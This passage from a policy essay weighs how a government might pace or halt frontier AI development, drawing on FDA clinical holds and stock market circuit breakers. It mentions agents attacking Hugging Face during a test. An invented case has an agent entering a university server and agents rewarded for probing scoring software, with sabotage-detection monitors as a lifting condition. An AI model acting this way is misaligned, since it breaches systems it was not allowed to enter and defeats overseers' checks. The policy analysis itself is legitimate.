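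In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

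Experts disagree about which incidents the planned US-China channel should be used for. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's standard but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline would be far too slow for this, because agents can do a great deal of damage in that time.

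Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that they also agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without a person involved. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details on their contents or when they would apply. None of these announcements limits training, research or release. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times'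 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

China's reaction to Amodei's September call for pacing was much less friendly. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Global Times describing the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The accusation has some basis, since Amodei does want to use chip controls to keep China behind. China's foreign and commerce ministries also objected to the November rule on rented chips. The measures that make it feasible for the United States to slow down alone could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. They might also give China something to bargain for, if Washington were willing to relax them.

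### Is slowing down at home enough?

Amodei relies mainly on domestic measures. Global coordination was the last of the three steps in his September essay, and Lifland observes that his November essay rarely mentions it. In the November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks from AI "very small". According to Zvi's summary, Amodei's answer on China is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

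Lifland disagrees about how much time is necessary. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI speeding up safety research. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, an agreement with China is probably necessary.

Amodei and Lifland disagree less about China than about how long safety research will take. If researchers need six more months, the United States could perhaps give them that time on its own. If they need five years, no plausible chip rule would extend the US lead far enough. Amodei has not given enough support for his optimism, and Zvi complains that he never explains why he believes AI can be built safely. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement that nobody can test yet. But if Lifland is wrong, the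 result is mostly delay, whereas a government that planned for six months and needed five years would discover its mistake only after losing its lead.

Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, China is his main objection and he should be putting far more effort into negotiations. If not, he opposes a pause even without a rival, so the length of the American lead isn't really what separates him from Lifland.

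## In what order to apply the restrictions, and when to lift them

A government that slows down alone has only a few months of lead over China to give up. If it uses up those months on a false alarm, it may have none left for a real one, so the choice of the first restriction matters. This table lists the restrictions from least to most burdensome, assuming that the law and the inspectors are already in place.

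| Restriction | Time to take effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting one model's access to tools or networks | Hours | Low, though some customers' tasks may stop halfway |
| Holding back a release | At once for unreleased models | Lost sales of the newest model |
| Waiting period | Months before it slows research much | Moderate, and small if AI adds little to research |
| Research compute cap | Weeks, while inspectors learn what each job is for | High: much of the research, and part of the lead over China |
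| General halt to frontier training | Days | Highest |

Most of the less burdensome restrictions are quick to apply. The general halt is the most burdensome, but it is also quick to apply because nobody has to judge which research is dangerous or work out how a company divides its chips. People therefore disagree about where to start.

### A halt first, or the narrowest restriction?

The AI Futures Project would begin with whatever is easiest to run and replace it as the government becomes more competent:

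1. Pause frontier training by making companies use all their computing power for outside customers.
2. Replace the pause with either compute shares or the nine-month rule for models used in research.
3. Once there are competent assessors, limit the risk itself.

This sequence lets officials act before they understand much, and use the pause to hire auditors and try out the next rule. The group is confident that aggressive restrictions should begin by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members disagree about whether to start them today, but all favour a moderate trial now.

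The group illustrates the last step with invented numbers, in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk that AI irreversibly takes over, and a good risk limit could reduce this to 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent total allows each of three frontier companies a risk of about 1 percent per month. These figures are consistent if the dangerous period lasts 17 months, because 0.99^(3 × 17) gives a 60 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. But if the assessors mistook a 3 percent monthly risk for 1 percent, the total risk over the same period would be 79 percent, higher than at full speed, so it seems right to put this step last.

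Leicht combines input limits, safety gates and speed limits so that each covers a weakness in the others. Input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but companies can game them. A safety gate tests for danger directly, but a company that passes every gate can still move faster than outsiders can follow. A speed limit gives outsiders time, but it doesn't make any particular model safe.

If nobody works out the details beforehand, Leicht expects frightened politicians to use blunt measures, such as shutting down a company or two, banning new models, or assigning all computing power to outside customers. The last of these is also the AI Futures Project's first step, but the group would have a second step ready, while Leicht is describing a government that has no further plan. IFP has a similar fear, and gives the proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of a poorly reasoned response.

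The essay *AI pause* favors halting AI development early. It argues that stopping takes time, so nobody can stop at the exact moment it becomes necessary, and that one pause would make a later one more likely. felipecalerof thinks a pause could easily come too early, and would instead combine adjustable compute limits with a deployment tax that starts at a set level of capability.

The choice between a halt and a narrower rule depends mostly on how long the narrower rule would take to set up. If a research compute cap needs four months of preparation and progress is running at twice its old pace, companies will make as much progress before the cap begins as they used to make in eight months. A halt could then be worth the disruption. If inspectors could start the cap next week, a halt would add little. A government that prepares well can therefore start with narrow rules, and should do so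 when the evidence points to one model or one company. An unprepared government facing a danger across the whole industry may have no option except a halt.

The order probably has to be different for agreements between countries. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Amodei considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. He thinks shared testing before release would be harder to achieve, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. An international halt without preparation would also be cruder than a domestic one. The AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, since neither could yet verify how the other was using its chips.

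### Drug trials and stock exchanges

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a trial of an unapproved drug by ordering a clinical hold. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds, which include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants, and an application with too little information to assess the risks. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, officials first try to settle the problem with the company. They can give the order by telephone but must send written reasons within 30 days.

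During the hold, the company can't give the drug to new patients. Those already taking it normally stop, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The company has to answer every deficiency in writing, and the FDA has 30 days to review a complete answer. The trial can't restart until the FDA says so, however long that takes. According to an FDA guidance document, a hold may be partial. Under FDA policy, only division directors can impose or lift a hold.

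Stock exchanges do almost the opposite. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading stops across the market for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent rule applies. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor page from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, gives these levels. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* also describes price bands and five-minute pauses for individual shares.

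The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid spread. On 16 March, the index had fallen far enough to trigger it one second after the market opened. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) reproduces the New York Stock Exchange's account, including an industry working group's conclusion that the halts seemed to calm the market without causing harm. The industry was assessing its own system, though. The halts gave people time to think but couldn't fix what had frightened them, and on three of the four days the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped.

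An AI regulator could learn from the practical problems with stock market trading halts. The main futures exchange had to stop trading manually, about a minute late, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. The thresholds needed correcting because an older version had failed to stop trading in the 2010 Flash Crash. After the 2020 halts, a task force asked for a backup measure in case the index became unavailable. A regulator that relies on one AI benchmark needs a backup even more. The most severe rules were also the least tested. When the first of the four halts came, Fortune (2020) noted that traders had never seen the rules for falls of 13 or 20 percent take effect.

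Both comparisons are imperfect. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) uses drug approval to argue that companies should keep developing AI at full speed and slow down only its release. That works for a drug, which harms nobody while it is stored in a laboratory, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The clinical hold is a closer parallel because it also covers testing, but it protects known patients who agreed to take part. Faster research on other drugs also doesn't make the drug on trial more dangerous, whereas the danger from AI may be the speed of the whole field.

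The FDA's standard would also be much stricter than any that now applies to AI. If missing information were enough to justify a hold, Apollo's finding that its tests gave no substantial evidence about Astra's alignment might have kept Astra off the market.

Stock exchanges have an easier job than an AI regulator in two ways. They know the index at every moment, whereas a change in the speed of AI progress takes months to measure. They can also safely end a trading halt after a fixed time, such as 15 minutes, because nothing has to be repaired first, but a leaking test environment will keep leaking until someone fixes it. An AI regulator should start some restrictions automatically, as the exchanges do, but end them only after someone has checked the repair, as the FDA does.

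### An invented case

The companies, dates and numbers in this case are invented. The case assumes that one American regulator has all the powers it needs, which none has today. In this scenario, five frontier companies already observe a 75-day waiting period.

| Date | Evidence | Restriction | Left free | Review | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2027 | During a test, Company A's agent enters a university's server and reads 300 files | No tools for that model or two others trained in the same way | Text-only use, training without tools, older products, the other four companies | 1 April | For offline tools: leak closed, and at most 4 unauthorised actions in 10,000 test runs. For network access: investigation finished and cause repaired |
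| 17 May | The best internal models gained 16 index points in six months, compared with the usual 7.5 | Waiting period rises to 150 days for all five companies | Sales, training runs, safety research, other research with older models | 16 August | At every company, monitors catch at least 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage, in two surprise tests a month apart |
| 16 August | Progress is still fast, and monitors at two companies catch fewer than 80 | Research compute capped at half its 1 March level for all five | Sales, published safety research, any other research within the cap | 15 November | The same monitoring test, then a gradual restart |
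| 15 November | All five companies have passed | Cap rises 40 percent a month | As before, with more research each month | Monthly | The cap ends when it no longer limits anyone |

In March, the officials know about one incident at one company, so they restrict one group of models. By 1 April, Company A has closed the leak, but its agents take nine unauthorised actions in 10,000 test runs on a copy of the network. That is slightly below the legal limit of 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could still be above it, so the order continues. Investigators then find that training had rewarded the agents for probing the scoring software. Company A retrains the model. The retrained model takes three unauthorised actions in the next 10,000 runs and regains its offline tools on 29 April. After the investigation ends on 14 June, the model may contact a short list of approved destinations.

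The May finding is less certain. A doubling of the usual pace would mean a rise of 15 points in six months, and the measured rise of 16 could easily be off by more than a point. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, there is a 63 percent chance that the pace has at least doubled, and the invented law requires more than 50 percent. A longer waiting period is a mild restriction, so it is a reasonable response even to evidence this weak.

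In August, the officials could justify a general halt, since progress is fast and some safeguards are failing. They choose a cap instead because three companies passed the test and the other two need chips to train and test better monitors. Under their order, a halt will follow if the two fail again in November, and the cap will loosen if an independent estimate puts the lead over China below four months.

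Suppose Company A used 100 units of compute for research on 1 March, the cap's baseline date, and its use was growing 2.5-fold a year. By August it uses about 150 units, so a cap of 50 units cuts its research compute by two-thirds. By 15 November it has the chips to use about 190 units. Lifting the cap in one step would let its research compute rise almost fourfold overnight.

Instead, the cap rises to 70 units that day, then to 98, 137, 192 and 269 over the next four months. By mid-March 2028, the cap is higher than the 260 or so units Company A could use, so it no longer limits the company. If any company had failed a monthly test, the cap would have stayed where it was. The longer waiting period remains until the cap is lifted. In general, officials should lift the most burdensome restriction first and keep the lighter ones during the restart, when new problems are likely to appear.

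The conditions for lifting these restrictions concern the monitors and the agents' behaviour. Slower progress is not enough, because a cap that works will itself slow progress. If the cap were lifted for that reason, the pace would rise again without anyone having fixed the underlying problems.

### How restrictions fail at the end

An order that doesn't state the condition for lifting it leaves the company guessing what to fix, as Anthropic found with the June order against Fable. The FDA avoids much of this by listing the deficiencies. But its procedures for biological products let officials continue a hold if they find new deficiencies when they answer the company, so a company might fix everything on the first list and still have to wait. An AI law could limit new objections to those based on new evidence.

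The law should also keep a temporary hold from lasting forever just because nobody makes a decision. The FDA may declare an application inactive if all its trials have been on hold for a year. It can also terminate the application, but the federal rule, eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*, normally requires the agency to propose this first and give the company a chance to respond. An AI regulator could likewise have a year to lift a hold on a model or begin a formal process to retire it.

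Automatic expiry causes the opposite problem, because a restriction can end while the danger remains. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) warned that a plateau in AI progress could make policymakers complacent. When few new harms appear, earlier warnings look like false alarms, and the industry pushes harder for looser rules. Leicht was writing about plateaus that happen on their own, but a successful slowdown would look much the same. A restriction could easily expire just when political support for renewing it is weakest.

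Capability could also jump when a halt ends, because companies would restart with all the chips and better methods they had accumulated. Suppose a halt lasts two years. If companies' stocks of chips grow 2.5-fold a year, they finish with 6.25 times as many. If better methods also triple efficiency each year, the same chips do nine times as much. The first big training run after the halt could then use 56 times as much effective compute as the last one before it, and the public would get two years of progress in the few months that one run takes. Spreading that increase evenly over a year would mean raising the limit by about 40 percent a month.

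Exchanges face a smaller version of this problem because orders pile up during a trading halt. They queue the orders and reopen with an auction, so the market doesn't have to absorb them one by one in a rush. Raising the compute limit gradually has a similar effect, but it also lengthens the delay. For a long international agreement, the AI Futures Project's plan includes what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with unused chips.

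Another approach is to stop training chips from accumulating. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by the Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describes a training pause of perhaps ten years, enforced through hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips suited only to running existing ones. When the pause ended, companies would have to wait for factories to produce new training chips, so the restart would be gradual even if officials planned it badly. But the proposal doesn't by itself address existing training chips, which could become far more powerful after ten years of improvements in methods.

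### Could a halt become permanent?

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that development would never properly restart. On this view, AI progress depends on steadily cheaper computing and on a huge rise in investment, and the investment depends on momentum. Markets are easily spooked, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period in which funding dries up. Only the slow improvement in chips would then remain. Since wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of human extinction, even a temporary halt looks like a terrible gamble.

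In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about the technology if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

Both could be partly right, because investors might stay away for a decade but eventually return. Bans on human cloning show that restrictions on a technology can last for decades, but cloning never had a large industry with hundreds of millions of customers pressing for its return. AI companies could also keep earning money from existing models during a halt, so funding would be less likely to collapse completely. Grace's reply seems to answer the fear of a permanent end better than the fear of a lost decade. How bad a lost decade would be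 depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without the halt.

The investment worry also conflicts with the worry about a jump, because if investors leave, companies won't keep buying chips and will have fewer to put to use at once when the halt ends. A large stockpile would be a sign that the money hasn't disappeared. Officials can't know beforehand which will happen, but they can watch chip orders during the halt. If orders keep rising, officials should plan a slower restart. If orders collapse, they could publish a firm schedule for resuming research once the safety conditions are met, so that investors have a reason to wait.
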